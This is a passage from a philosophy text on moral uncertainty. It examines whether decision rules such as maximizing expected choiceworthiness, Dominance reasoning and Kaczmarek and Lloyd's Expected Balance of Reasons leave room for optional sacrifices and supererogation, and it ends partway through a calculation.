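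MacAskill and colleagues have two replies. One is that the objection counts demandingness twice. If Singer's conclusion is too demanding, that is evidence against it, and the agent should lower their credence in it. The agent can't then use the same consideration again to reject MEC. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to rejecting MEC because it sometimes implies that people shouldn't eat meat, on the grounds that eating meat isn't wrong, when the agent is unsure whether it is wrong.

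MacAskill and Ord consider a critic who says these are separate complaints, one about what morality demands and one about what rationality demands. They find it odd to call a theory of rationality too demanding. Tarsney explains why it might be odd. Morality may be a human practice that has to make room for human weakness, whereas standards of rationality come from consistency and coherence, which have no obvious connection with how hard those standards are to meet.

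Sung is not persuaded that the objection to MEC involves double-counting. She thinks that people have intuitions about what someone should do given their moral uncertainty, as well as about what morality itself requires, and that the objection relies only on the former. Similarly, on Sung's view, a philosopher who has already lowered her credence in every moral theory that requires the impossible can still reject a rule for moral uncertainty because it requires the impossible, without double-counting.

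Another problem with the reply is that lowering one's credence in a demanding theory doesn't change what one should do under MEC if the permissive theory scores the options equally. Someone who finds Singer's conclusion so demanding that she cuts her credence in it from 50 percent to 1 percent still has to give the money away. Her doubts had no effect, so she isn't counting them twice when she raises them as an objection to MEC.

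The other reply supplies what is missing. MacAskill and colleagues agree that the quick argument for giving is suspicious, and they trace the fault to leaving out prudential reasons. They consider three possibilities:

| | Singer is right | Singer is wrong, and self-interest is a reason to keep the money | Singer is wrong, and self-interest is no reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Permissible | Slightly wrong | Permissible |
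| Don't give | Gravely wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

The middle column adds a reason not to give, which produces the rough thresholds for giving. Slight doubt is no longer enough to justify a life of sacrifice. One first has to work out how probable Singer's conclusion is, and that takes ordinary moral philosophy.

This is a good answer to the complaint that MEC always demands the sacrifice. But in the middle column, giving the money away is "slightly wrong" if Singer is wrong and self-interest counts. Hardly anyone who rejects Singer's conclusion believes that. They think giving is generous but optional.

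### Sung's dilemma

Sung bases her main objection on this point. She uses the name "Expanded MEC" for the version of MEC that includes prudential reasons, and applies it to her Burning Building case, where a small credence in act utilitarianism counts in favor of a fatal rescue.

If the rescuer's prudential reasons are too weak to outweigh the contribution from act utilitarianism, going in has the higher total and MEC requires her to die, which is the demandingness objection again. If her reasons are strong enough to outweigh that contribution, staying out has the higher total and MEC forbids her to go in. Most people would say that she may do either.

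The bystander's case shows how little room there is in between. Let s be the strength of her prudential reason to keep her legs. The balance in favor of the sacrifice is

(0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × s) = 2 − 0.8s

She must make the sacrifice if s is below 2.5 and must not make it if s is above 2.5, so she has a choice only if s is exactly 2.5. Making prudential reasons stronger or weaker only changes which option is required.

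Sung finds the same problem with acts that are permitted but bad. In her example, a person's sibling is dying of kidney failure, and that person is the only compatible donor. The potential donor is almost certain that she has no obligation to donate, although refusing would be worse than donating. If the scores include only moral reasons, her small doubt is enough to require her to donate. Once they include her strong reasons to keep the kidney, refusing has the higher total, so she is required to let her sibling die. A rule that permitted this might be defensible, but it is hard to see how a rule that required it could be.

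Sung traces the problem to the combination of two features. MEC is a maximizing rule, so it requires whatever it permits unless the totals tie. And Expanded MEC treats the agent's interests like any other reason, so they can make an act required or forbidden. In ordinary morality, the prospect of a serious loss excuses the bystander from stopping the trolley, but it doesn't make it wrong for her to stop it. Other people's interests, by contrast, can make it wrong for her to do something she would like to do. (Some philosophers think that people have duties to themselves, so this contrast can be disputed.) Kaczmarek and Lloyd similarly object that defenders of Expanded MEC misconstrue prerogatives. In their view, a prerogative lets people choose to put their own interests first, but these defenders treat it as a case in which people's reasons favor doing so.

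A defender of Expanded MEC might object that MEC is only about what is rational, so going into the burning building is irrational but morally admirable, not forbidden. Sung gives three arguments against this reply. First, a purely rational rule would have no moral force, and an agent who didn't care about right and wrong could satisfy it without doing anything to reduce her risk of acting wrongly. Second, if rationality and morality conflicted, an agent trying to make a moral decision would have no evident reason to side with rationality. Third, the reply doesn't fit what MacAskill and colleagues mean by an appropriate act, which is one that a rational *and morally conscientious* person could choose.

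The appeal to their definition seems the most damaging. On Expanded MEC, someone who gives a large share of her income to charity or donates a kidney to a dying sibling may be acting as no rational and conscientious person would. That is a strange thing to say about people usually held up as examples of conscientiousness.

### Letting the agent weigh her own interests

Sung's solution, Discretionary MEC, lets agents decide how much their own interests count. They may give their prudential reasons full weight, some weight or none. An act is appropriate if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness for at least one weight in that range.

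Let w be the weight the bystander chooses, from 0 (her interests don't count) to 1 (they count in full). Her credence is still 0.2 in the demanding theory, which favors the sacrifice by 10. She has 0.8 credence in common sense, which permits both acts, so its moral reasons don't favor either. The only reason it contributes is a prudential one, worth 5 points against the sacrifice. The balance is

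(0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 5 × w) = 2 − 4w

If she ignores her own interests, the balance is 2 and the sacrifice ranks higher. If she counts them in full, the balance is −2 and refusing ranks higher. The ranking switches at w = 0.5, and she may choose a weight on either side of that point, so both acts are appropriate.

The bystander may refuse at any credence in the demanding theory up to one third, and she may make the sacrifice whatever her credence is. Her freedom to do either therefore doesn't depend on a coincidence, as it does under the other versions of MEC. Whether she may refuse does depend on how confident she is in her prerogative, as Kaczmarek and Lloyd think it should under a good theory of appropriateness.

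Discretionary MEC also preserves the idea that some appropriate acts are better than others. Sung counts an act as supererogatory under moral uncertainty if it ranks highest only when the agent gives her own interests much less than full weight, and as suberogatory if it ranks highest only when she gives them close to full weight. In the kidney case, the potential donor may donate or refuse, but refusing is still worse for other people.

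The discretion has a lower limit. A donor with the bystander's credences can give away none, half or all of her savings. On the demanding theory, giving half scores 8 and giving everything scores 10. On common sense, her loss counts 1.25 points against giving half and 5 points against giving everything, because losing the second half would hurt far more. Giving nothing scores 0 on both theories.

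| Weight on her own interests | Give nothing | Give half | Give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| w = 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| w = 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −2 |

Giving everything is best if w is below about 0.13, and giving half is best at any higher weight, so she may do either. She must not keep all her savings, because that isn't best at any weight she is allowed to choose. The least she has to do is the act that is best at full weight.

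Sung argues that the agent's discretion follows from the difference between what people may do to themselves and what they may do to others. This is her reply to the possible objection that the discretion is just a parameter the agent can adjust until she gets the answer she wants. Sung also cites independent support. Jonathan Parry argues that if someone repudiates the benefits an act would bring her, others can't justify the act by pointing to those benefits. It would be surprising if she couldn't also set such benefits aside in her own decisions. Seth Lazar bases the option to favor or sacrifice one's own interests on self-ownership.

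Horton and Ross have since proposed a rule with a similar structure. On their view, an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to a permissible set of preferences, so more than one option can be permissible if there is more than one such set.

### Sacrifices that cost more than they achieve

Sung concedes that Discretionary MEC still forbids some acts that people regard as heroic. In a variation on Burning Building, firefighters are on their way and will save the person inside, but he will lose both his legs. A passerby could save his legs by going in, but she would certainly suffer worse injuries. She is almost sure that going in is supererogatory, but she has a small credence in act utilitarianism, which forbids it because it increases the total harm.

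Giving her own interests no weight doesn't help, because act utilitarianism still treats her injuries as a moral reason against the rescue, as it would anyone else's. With w at 0, common sense scores the two acts equally, so the small credence in act utilitarianism decides against the rescue. This is swamping by indifference again, but here it removes her permission to make the sacrifice. Giving the rescue a higher score on common sense might restore that permission, but it would also bring back the problem of an agent who is certain that a sacrifice is optional and has to make it anyway.

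Sung considers letting the agent give her own interests a negative weight, so that harm to herself would count in favor of an act. Sung worries that this is ad hoc and doubts it would be enough to offset the utilitarian prohibition. A more serious worry is that if an injury to the agent counts in favor of the rescue, it also counts in favor of her hurting herself for no reason.

She has more hope for Selfless Utilitarianism, which counts everyone's pleasures and pains except the agent's. Suppose an agent can give up 6 units of well-being to give a stranger 5. The sacrifice scores −1 on act utilitarianism and +5 on Selfless Utilitarianism. If the agent has 4 percent credence in act utilitarianism and 1 percent in Selfless Utilitarianism, the balance is (0.01 × 5) − (0.04 × 1) = 0.01, and the agent may make the sacrifice. If the sacrifice would give the stranger only 1 unit, the scores are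 −5 and +1, the balance is −0.19, and the agent may not make it.

Sung doesn't think it implausible to forbid the second exchange, but others would disagree. Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe Daniel Muñoz's view that, because a person's legs are her own, she may give them up just to save someone else's finger, though this would perhaps be foolish.

The remedy also relies on a theory that Sung finds somewhat implausible. She cites a paper by Theodore Sider for it, but Sider endorses a different view, Self/Other Utilitarianism, which Sung thinks is much more plausible. That view permits such sacrifices but doesn't rank them above refusing, so it adds nothing in favor of going in. Whether the passerby may go in therefore depends on whether she has a little credence in the less plausible theory. Sung is prepared to accept some limits of this kind because, as she rightly says, Discretionary MEC forbids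 far fewer supererogatory acts than Expanded MEC and is far less demanding than MEC without prudential reasons.

Discretion over one's own interests can't protect permissions that have nothing to do with self-interest. Suppose someone has already decided to give away $500 and is almost certain that she may choose any reputable charity, but has a small credence in a theory on which she must choose the one that does the most good. She gives up the same $500 either way, so the balance is the same at every w, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires her to give to the most effective charity. An agent with no interests of its own would be in her position in every choice it made.

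## The argument that the possibly required act is the safe choice

If one act is certainly at least as well supported by reasons as its rival, and possibly better supported, an agent should choose it. This argument against permissions is simpler than the one from MEC, and it doesn't require moral theories to share a common scale. It therefore also applies to someone who doubts that they share one and so refuses to add up choiceworthiness across them.

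Jane's choice of the risotto over the foie gras is an example. In decision theory's terms, the risotto dominates the foie gras. MacAskill and colleagues call the general principle Dominance. If some of the theories an agent finds credible rank one act above another, and all the rest rank the two equally, the first act is more appropriate. The principle uses only each theory's ranking, so it doesn't matter how big the differences are or how probable the theories are, as long as the agent has some credence in each.

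A rule can therefore swamp permissions without adding up any scores. The simplest form of My Favorite Theory violates Dominance, because it lets Jane order either dish if her favorite theory permits both. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend an amended version that avoids this. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, an agent whose favorite theory permits all her options turns to her second favorite, and then to her third if necessary. So someone with 0.9 credence in a permissive theory and 0.1 in a demanding one must donate her $500 under this rule too.

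### Ross's argument about nihilism

Jacob Ross used this kind of reasoning in 2006 to argue that people may ignore moral nihilism when they decide what to do. He defines nihilism as the view that good and bad are illusions. On this view, no option is better than any other, and no two options are equally good.

In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Ross imagines that he must send a runaway trolley either left or right. He has 0.99 credence in nihilism and 0.01 credence in a moral theory on which it would be better to send the trolley left. His argument has four steps:

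1. His credence in the moral theory gives him some reason to send the trolley left.
2. Sending it left could fail to be the rational choice only if his credence in nihilism gave him a strong enough reason to send it right.
3. On nihilism there is nothing good or bad about either option, so his credence in nihilism gives him no reason to favor either.
4. The reason to send the trolley left is therefore unopposed, and he should send it left.

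The argument would work just as well if his credence in the moral theory were one in a million. But it would fail if he also had a little credence in a theory on which sending the trolley right was better, because he would then have a reason to send it right.

MEC can't reach the same result, because each option's total would include 0.99 times its score on nihilism, and on nihilism it has no score. (A score of zero would cause no trouble, but that belongs to a different theory, on which all options are equally good.) A sum with an undefined term is itself undefined, so any credence in nihilism, however small, would leave MEC with no recommendation. MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) treats this as a serious problem for applying expected value reasoning to moral uncertainty, and argues that Ross's argument doesn't solve it.

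### MacAskill's cycle

MacAskill first states Ross's principle in a loose form. If some theories favor one act over another, and no theory favors the second over the first, the agent should choose the first. This looks like Dominance, but it is stronger, because it also applies when a theory can't compare the two acts at all. With three theories and three options, it can lead in a circle:

| | Favors | Can't compare |
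|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A over B | C with A or B |
| Theory 2 | B over C | A with B or C |
| Theory 3 | C over A | B with A or C |

One theory favors A over B and none favors B over A, so the agent should choose A over B. By the same reasoning, she should choose B over C, and C over A. The principle therefore implies, for each option, that she should choose a different one.

MacAskill gives the example of a world leader choosing a population policy. Under policy A, a billion people live at welfare level 4 and another billion at level 2, with moderate damage to the environment. Under B, two billion people live at level 2 and the environment is unharmed. Under C, five billion people live at level 2 and another five billion at level 1, and the environment is unharmed.

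- The leader's first theory compares average welfare, but only between populations of the same size. It favors A over B and can't rank C.
- Her second theory values average welfare and the environment but has no way to trade one against the other. It favors B over C, because average welfare is higher and the environment is the same. It can't rank A, which has the highest average but also the most damage.
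- Her third theory values total welfare and equality, again with no way to trade them off. It favors C over A on both counts. It can't rank B, which is perfectly equal but has the lowest total.

None of these theories is outlandish, and people with doubts about population ethics might well have some credence in views like all three.

Another of MacAskill's objections is closer to swamping. Suppose an agent has 99 percent credence in a theory on which C is far better than A and neither can be compared with B. She has 1 percent credence in a theory on which A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C. The loose principle ranks A above B and B above C. She then can't rank C above A without making her ranking circular, although she is almost certain that C is far better.

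To fix this, MacAskill restricts the principle to cases in which every theory that doesn't favor the first act gives equal reason for both, which makes it the same as Dominance. In the population case, no theory ranks any two policies equally, so the restricted principle never applies and the circle disappears. Unfortunately for Ross, it doesn't apply to the trolley case either, since the two options aren't equally good under nihilism.

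Tarsney thinks Ross can get around this by using the philosopher John Broome's definition of equality. Two things are equally good if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. If nihilism is true, nothing is better than anything else, so any two options meet these conditions trivially. But policies A and C don't meet them on the leader's first theory, because A is better than B and C isn't. With this definition, the restricted principle covers Ross's trolley case without bringing back the cycle.

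Tarsney is more worried that a thoroughgoing nihilist denies that there is anything people should do, including following Dominance. If Ross is 99 percent confident in this nihilism, he can be at most 1 percent confident in Dominance, the principle he relies on to ignore it. In a footnote, Ross limits his argument to nihilists who still think people should act on whatever moral beliefs they have. Tarsney replies that this excludes the more plausible kinds of nihilism.

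### From nihilism to supererogation

Tarsney uses the same reasoning against permissions. In his main example, someone can spend $500 on a new television or donate it to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. She is sure that donating is either obligatory or supererogatory, but she doesn't know which. The argument can be set out like this:

1. If donating is obligatory, she has more reason to donate than to buy the television.
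2. If donating is supererogatory, she has at least as much reason to donate as to buy the television.
3. She is certain that donating is one or the other, and has some credence in each.
4. If one act is certainly at least as well supported by reasons as another, and possibly better supported, rationality requires her to choose it.

So rationality requires her to donate the money, even if she thinks that donating is probably optional.

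Most philosophers accept the first premise, though Tarsney notes that Philippa Foot denied it. The second is more controversial because "reason" here covers reasons of every kind, including the agent's own interest in having a television. Tarsney thinks most supererogatory acts are better overall, not only morally better, which supports this premise. The premise would also hold if the two acts were tied, so the argument applies equally to defenders of permissions who think an optional sacrifice scores higher than refusing and to those who think the two score the same.

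The argument covers fewer cases than the Jansenists' rule. If she had promised the television to her mother, both options might be wrong. Neither would then be certain to have at least as much reason behind it as the other, so Dominance would not apply.

### Reasons that the agent may set aside

One account of permissions makes the second premise harder to apply. Joseph Raz suggested that people are sometimes entitled to exclude certain reasons when deciding what to do. On this view, the woman with the $500 has more reason to donate at first, but she may set aside some of the reasons for donating. If she does, the remaining reasons favor buying the television. Tarsney considers this the most plausible way to understand supererogation.

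Which act is better supported therefore seems to depend on what she chooses. If she is certain of this account and 60 percent confident that she will buy the television, she should be 60 percent confident that the balance of reasons will favor buying it. She can no longer be sure that donating will be at least as well supported, so Dominance seems not to apply.

Tarsney's solution is to look separately at what her reasons would be if she donated and what they would be if she bought the television:

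| | Act with more reason behind it if she donates | Act with more reason behind it if she buys the television |
|---|---|---|
| Donating is obligatory | Donating | Donating |
| Donating is optional, and she may set reasons aside | Donating | Buying the television |

Donating is what she has most reason to do on either view, but buying the television is what she has most reason to do only if donating is optional.

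His final dominance principle generalizes this. An agent must not choose act P over act O if three conditions hold:

- On every theory she finds credible, if she chooses O, she has at least as much reason to choose O as P.
- On at least one of those theories, if she chooses O, she has more reason to choose O.
- On at least one of them, if she chooses P, she still has more reason to choose O.

The third condition separates the two acts here. If she has even slight credence that she can't set the reasons aside, the condition holds and she has to donate. She could buy the television if she were certain that she could set them aside, because the condition would then fail. So the final principle treats a permission just as MEC did in the original $500 case.

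### Two ways the argument can fail

**Parity.** The argument stops working if the agent has any credence that donating and buying the television are on a par, or that they can't be compared. Broome's definition helped with nihilism, but it doesn't help here. If the options are on a par, a slightly more effective donation would be better than the original donation but perhaps not better than the television, so the original donation and the television aren't equally good on his definition. Going back to the looser principle would restore the argument, but it would also bring back the cycles.

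Parity thus has the outsized influence that demanding theories usually have. Dominance reasoning does not require an agent to donate if she is 99 percent confident that donating is obligatory and 1 percent confident that the options are on a par. Tarsney's main defense is that parity fits badly with people's admiration for generous donors. That gives the agent some reason to doubt parity, but hardly enough to rule it out, which the argument requires.

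**Permission to act against the balance of reasons.** The argument also has a problem if the agent believes that she may knowingly choose an act that she has less reason to do. Tarsney's example is the Egoistic Permissions Principle. On this principle, an agent may always choose the option that is best for herself among those that break no moral constraint, such as the constraints against killing or breaking promises. She may do so even if she has more reason overall to do something else.

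The Egoistic Permissions Principle is a claim about what is rational. If it is true, the woman with the $500 may rationally buy the television, which contradicts Dominance. Her credences in two contradictory claims can't add up to more than 1, so if she has 0.6 credence in the principle, she can have at most 0.4 in Dominance. She then thinks Dominance is more likely false than true, and Tarsney asks how rationality could require her to follow it.

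If her credence in a view that contradicts Dominance, such as the Egoistic Permissions Principle, is above 0.5, she can't consistently think that Dominance is probably true. If it is below 0.5, she can, unless she also has too much credence in other views that contradict Dominance. For example, if she has 0.4 credence in the Egoistic Permissions Principle and 0.2 in thoroughgoing nihilism, which also contradicts Dominance, her credence in Dominance can be no higher than 0.4.

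It is odd that the woman's being 99 percent confident that morality permits her to buy the television makes no difference to what she should do, while her being 60 percent confident that rationality permits it puts the requirement to donate in doubt.

Tarsney responds that he finds it close to a conceptual truth that rationality requires people to do what their beliefs give them most reason to do. If so, few people should have much credence in a view like the Egoistic Permissions Principle. He also suggests that Dominance might apply to people whether or not they believe it. In that case, the woman would still be required to donate even if she gave the opposing view more than half her credence.

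### The conclusion about giving and its limit

Tarsney concludes that a typical middle-class person in a rich country must give at least until she starts to think that giving more might be worse overall than keeping the money. He calls this the point of all-things-considered uncertainty. It normally comes well before the point of marginal utility, Singer's more demanding limit, where giving more would harm the donor as much as it helped anyone else.

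Tarsney doesn't say exactly where the point lies. He asks whether an American family would be making a mistake by living on $50,000 a year instead of $60,000 if this saved the equivalent of three lives every year. He accepts that opinions may differ, but he doesn't expect anyone to think that the family would do worse overall by giving $1,000 a year, so it must give at least that much. By contrast, a Wall Street worker who moved his family into a hovel to pay for more deworming treatments might be wronging his family. The risk of wronging the poor might still be greater, but dominance reasoning can't weigh one risk against the other.

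Tarsney is more confident about where people should give. In his example, a billionaire donates $1 million to the local art museum every year, and a friend suggests a health program in the developing world instead. The billionaire will give the same amount either way. If she hasn't promised the money to the museum, it is hard to believe that choosing the health program would be worse overall, and it might be obligatory. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to people who are sure that vegetarianism or voting is at least as well supported as the alternative but don't know whether it is a duty.

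Tarsney points out that most of these conclusions favor utilitarianism. He suspects this is because utilitarian theories are the only plausible ones that make nearly every choice a matter of obligation. When other theories leave a choice open, the only possible obligation is often a utilitarian one. If the agent has some credence in utilitarianism, dominance can never require an act that fails to maximize utility, because utilitarianism counts against that act.

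The main limit of this argument is that Dominance applies only when the agent is certain that the possibly required act is no worse than the alternative. Suppose the woman with the $500 has 0.9 credence that donating is optional, 0.09 that it is obligatory, and 0.01 in egoism, on which she should buy the television. Dominance no longer applies, because donating is worse according to egoism. Taken literally, her point of all-things-considered uncertainty then comes at the first dollar. Tarsney doubts that most people have, or should have, much credence in egoism, but the literal argument fails if they have any at all.

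He suggests treating Dominance as a limiting case of a more general rule, such as maximizing expected value. As her credence that buying the television is better approaches zero, it becomes more certain that donating has the higher expected value. This is plausible, but it gives up much of the argument's appeal. If the theory on which donating is optional scores the two acts equally, donating has the higher expected value unless the stakes on egoism are more than nine times those on the demanding theory. She can't tell whether they are without the common scale that Dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

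The more general version is also less extreme, because Tarsney states it for agents who are nearly certain that an act is either obligatory or supererogatory and have "substantial credence" that it is obligatory. A one-in-a-million doubt that she may keep the money would not meet the second condition.

### The reply that moral uncertainty changes nothing

Brian Weatherson holds that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what people ought to do, which counts against Dominance as well as MEC. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) defends a similar view that she calls Actualism. According to Actualism, what people should do depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral theory is actually true, while their moral beliefs usually make no difference.

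If Harman is right, permissions can't be swamped. If morality allows the woman to buy the television, she may buy it, no matter how unsure she is. But if donating is obligatory, her confidence that it is optional doesn't excuse her.

Two of Harman's cases show the difference between factual and moral doubt. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practice her shooting, but she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She obviously shouldn't shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he already taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has 10 percent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. He is 90 percent confident that he ought to teach her, but he doesn't think failing to would be very serious. A stakes-sensitive rule could require Bob to break his promise, just as it requires Barbara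 to break hers. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

Bob's case is a strong objection to MEC but not directly to Dominance. Each of his options is wrong on one of the views he takes seriously, so neither dominates the other. Someone could agree with Harman about Bob and still think Jane should order the risotto.

Harman's main argument applies to both rules. If people should act on their moral beliefs, then someone certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires. People are to blame for an act only if, given their beliefs, they should not have done it. So certainty about a false moral view would excuse people who did terrible things because of it. Harman denies that such certainty excuses them. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect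 its finances. Max knows that he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy.

Harman contrasts Max with Anne, who gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. Anne isn't to blame, because she doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but Max has no such excuse. Harman argues that a critic who blames Max only for failing to think properly about morality understates his guilt. She adds that people can think hard about ethics, listen to the arguments and still get it badly wrong.

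MacAskill and colleagues agree that mere certainty is no excuse, even for Hitler if he was certain he was right. But they think someone like Susan, the doctor who splits the drug between a human and a chimpanzee, is different because she has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her and is trying to avoid a grave wrong. They seem right about Susan, but this doesn't fully answer Harman, who can describe a version of Max who has also done his best.

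In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) rejects both of Harman's premises. He argues that the standards for blame may differ from the standards for rational choice. On a utilitarian view, for example, whether to blame Max depends on whether blaming him would do any good, not on whether he acted rationally, so he could be both rational and blameworthy.

Tarsney also thinks that false moral beliefs sometimes excuse people. He adapts a case from Samuel Kerstein about a colonel who is about to be captured. She knows where several persecuted families are hiding and expects to reveal it under torture. After careful thought, she concludes that morality permits her to kill herself to protect them, and she does so. If her reasoning contained a subtle error, and suicide was wrong even in her situation, her sincere mistake surely reduces her blame. But this case does less damage to Harman's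 argument than Tarsney suggests, because she needs only one case like Max's to show that certainty doesn't always excuse. Tarsney's point about separating blame from rationality is the stronger reply.

Weatherson argues from self-interest instead. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, a man could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful, but he knows it won't move him. He thinks it unlikely but possible that appreciating beauty would make his life better, and stopping would have no downside. Weatherson thinks the man makes no mistake by going straight home. If Dominance doesn't apply to self-interest, it would be surprising for it to apply to morality.

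MacAskill and colleagues reply that it is hard to imagine the man giving up nothing by making the visit, since he could be doing something he enjoys. They change the case so that he chooses between two equally long and tiring routes home, one of which passes great works of architecture. They think he should clearly take that route. This seems less clear than they suggest, but it is at least odd to think he has no reason to prefer it.

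They also reject Weatherson's charge that it is fetishistic to care about doing right as such. A good person can care about helping the poor and also about whether she is acting rightly. Weatherson himself allows that someone might reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. The woman with the $500 could similarly reason that donating certainly isn't selfish, while buying the television might be.

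Another difficulty for Harman and Weatherson is how someone who accepts their view is supposed to make a decision. According to Tarsney, she can only act on the theory she thinks most likely or choose without any rational basis. If she acts on the likeliest theory, her moral beliefs matter after all, and she is following My Favorite Theory. Harman would probably reply with her comparison to someone who mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one. That person shouldn't believe its conclusions, even though she thinks she should. That may be true, but it doesn't help the woman with the $500. She knows what the money would do for her and for other people, but she doesn't know whether she is free to keep it.

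Tarsney's own position has a related weakness. He suggests that Dominance might apply even to people who doubt it. He takes this idea from Weatherson, who argues that some standards must apply regardless of belief. Otherwise, anyone who doubted a rule would need a second rule for handling that doubt, a third for doubts about the second, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can't actually keep doubting at ever higher levels, but they admit that any theory of decision-making must include something that applies even to people who doubt it. Weatherson thinks the true moral theory has this status. If he is right, someone who is in fact permitted to buy the television is permitted even when she is unsure of it. Tarsney has to explain why a principle of rationality can apply regardless of belief while a moral permission can't. He answers that rationality consists in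 acting consistently with one's own beliefs about what there is reason to do.

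## Decision rules that count permissions separately

MEC and Dominance both imply that the woman with $500 should donate it. Both also assume that a moral theory gives each act a single amount of support, though MEC adds the amounts up and Dominance only ranks them. Kaczmarek and Lloyd think the assumption of a single amount is the mistake. If donating is supererogatory, there can be strong reasons to donate and also strong reasons that make it permissible to buy the television instead. The reasons of the second kind justify buying the television without making it the better choice, so a rule that only compares how much support each act has leaves them out.

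### Why one number is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a standard test in ethics, on which an act is permissible if no alternative is supported by weightier reasons. In one of its examples, a bystander could rescue a child from a burning building but would suffer severe burns. Her reason to save the child has a weight of 100, and her reason to avoid the burns has a weight of 500. The test therefore requires her to stay outside, although most people would say that staying outside is merely permissible and that going in would be supererogatory. Changing the weights leads back to Sung's dilemma, but now within a single moral theory and before the bystander is uncertain about anything.

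A defender of single weights might say that the two reasons only have to be roughly equal. The philosopher Joshua Gert argued in *Requiring and justifying* (2003) that single weights lead to intransitive or counterintuitive claims about which reasons are roughly equal. Suppose the bystander may go in or stay out whether there is one child inside or two. Then her reason to avoid the burns is roughly equal to her reason to save one child and to her reason to save two. But those last two reasons aren't roughly equal, because if she could save either one child or two others without being harmed herself, she would have to save the two.

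Gert concluded that reasons have two separate kinds of strength. A reason's requiring strength is how much it counts towards making an act required, and its justifying strength is how much it counts towards making the act permitted. In a later book, *Brute Rationality*, he rejected the idea that someone with only two conflicting reasons must always act on the stronger one, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

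Kaczmarek and Lloyd use the same distinction to define what a moral theory permits. Write Req(A) for the total requiring strength of the reasons for act A, and Just(A) for their total justifying strength. Then:

- A is permissible if Just(A) ≥ Req(B) for every alternative B.
- A is required if Req(A) > Just(B) for every alternative B.

An act's justifying strength can't be lower than its requiring strength, because morality must permit whatever it requires. But it can be higher, which allows two acts to be permissible without being tied. Suppose the bystander's reason to avoid the burns has a justifying strength of 500 and no requiring strength, while her reason to save the child has 100 of each. She may stay outside, since 500 is more than 100, and she may go in, since 100 is more than 0. A second child would raise both 100s to 200, and she would still be permitted to do either.

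### Rights against oneself

A reason that justifies an act without making it any more required may seem mysterious. Kaczmarek and Lloyd take their main example of such a reason from Muñoz's *From Rights to Prerogatives*. Muñoz starts from two common beliefs, that it is wrong to throw a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people and that nobody has to throw herself in front of it either. He traces both to the rights people have over their own bodies, which they hold against everyone, including themselves.

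In Muñoz's example, Amanda can save a stranger, Bert, only by crushing her own arm. If the arm were somebody else's, she would need that person's consent. Since it is hers, she needs only her own, which she gives by deciding to go ahead. So her right can never make the sacrifice wrong. Shelly Kagan had earlier considered the opposing argument that crushing the arm without Amanda's consent would be wrong, so she doesn't have to do it if she doesn't consent. Muñoz objects that this turns an optional sacrifice into a forbidden one whenever the agent declines to make it.

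Muñoz's own solution depends on the difference between making a decision and defending it. While Amanda is deciding, her right gives her no reason to refuse, because it would lapse the moment she chose to crush the arm. But if she refuses and someone demands to know why, she can answer that it is her arm and she isn't willing to harm it. Muñoz compares two people who decline to give a patient a kidney. One won't steal a stranger's kidney because "it's theirs," the other won't donate because "it's mine," and neither needs to claim that the patient's life matters less.

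The hardest objection Muñoz considers involves a treasure behind a door with a bomb attached. The bomb switches itself off whenever he comes near, so he couldn't defend leaving the treasure there by pointing to the bomb. Amanda's right would also switch off, so the objection is that she shouldn't be able to point to it either. Muñoz replies that a bomb matters only because it might explode, whereas a right matters in itself. This seems right about rights as most people understand them, but he admits that the reply isn't available to consequentialists who think rights matter only because violating them is a bad outcome.

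Kaczmarek and Lloyd need only claim that Muñoz's view is coherent and that a reasonable person might give it some credence. They don't argue that it is correct. Berker disputes even the distinction between the two strengths. In *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, he argues that a reason's weight can't be defined by its tendency to push an act towards being required or permitted, which is how Kaczmarek and Lloyd define it, and that existing proposals for combining the two strengths have wildly implausible implications. If he is right, their rule needs a different foundation. But an agent who finds his arguments inconclusive may still have some credence in a view like Muñoz's, and she needs some way to take it into account.

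### Expected Balance of Reasons

Kaczmarek and Lloyd call their rule Expected Balance of Reasons (EBR). The agent uses her credences to calculate each act's expected requiring strength and, separately, its expected justifying strength. She then applies the test of permissibility to these expected strengths. Act A is appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

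They illustrate the rule with Self Sacrifice, in which a bystander can save five people from a trolley by giving up her legs. She has a credence of 0.5 in Muñoz's view and 0.5 in Singer's utilitarianism, on which the two strengths are always equal.

| | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, on Muñoz's view | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rescue, on Muñoz's view | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse, on Singer's view | 0.5 | 0.5 |
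| Rescue, on Singer's view | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse, expected | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Rescue, expected | 5 | 5 |

Each person on the track adds one point to the reason for the rescue. The half point is the bystander's prudential reason to keep her legs. The 10 comes from her right over her body, so on Muñoz's view she may refuse unless more than ten people are in danger.

Refusing is appropriate because its expected justifying strength, 5.25, is greater than the rescue's requiring strength, 5. The rescue is also appropriate, since 5 is greater than 0.5. If eight people are in danger, the rescue has a requiring strength of 8 on both views, which is greater than 5.25, so the bystander has to give up her legs.

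A short calculation shows how confident she has to be in her prerogative before she may rely on it. If p is her credence in Muñoz's view, refusing has an expected justifying strength of

10p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 9.5p

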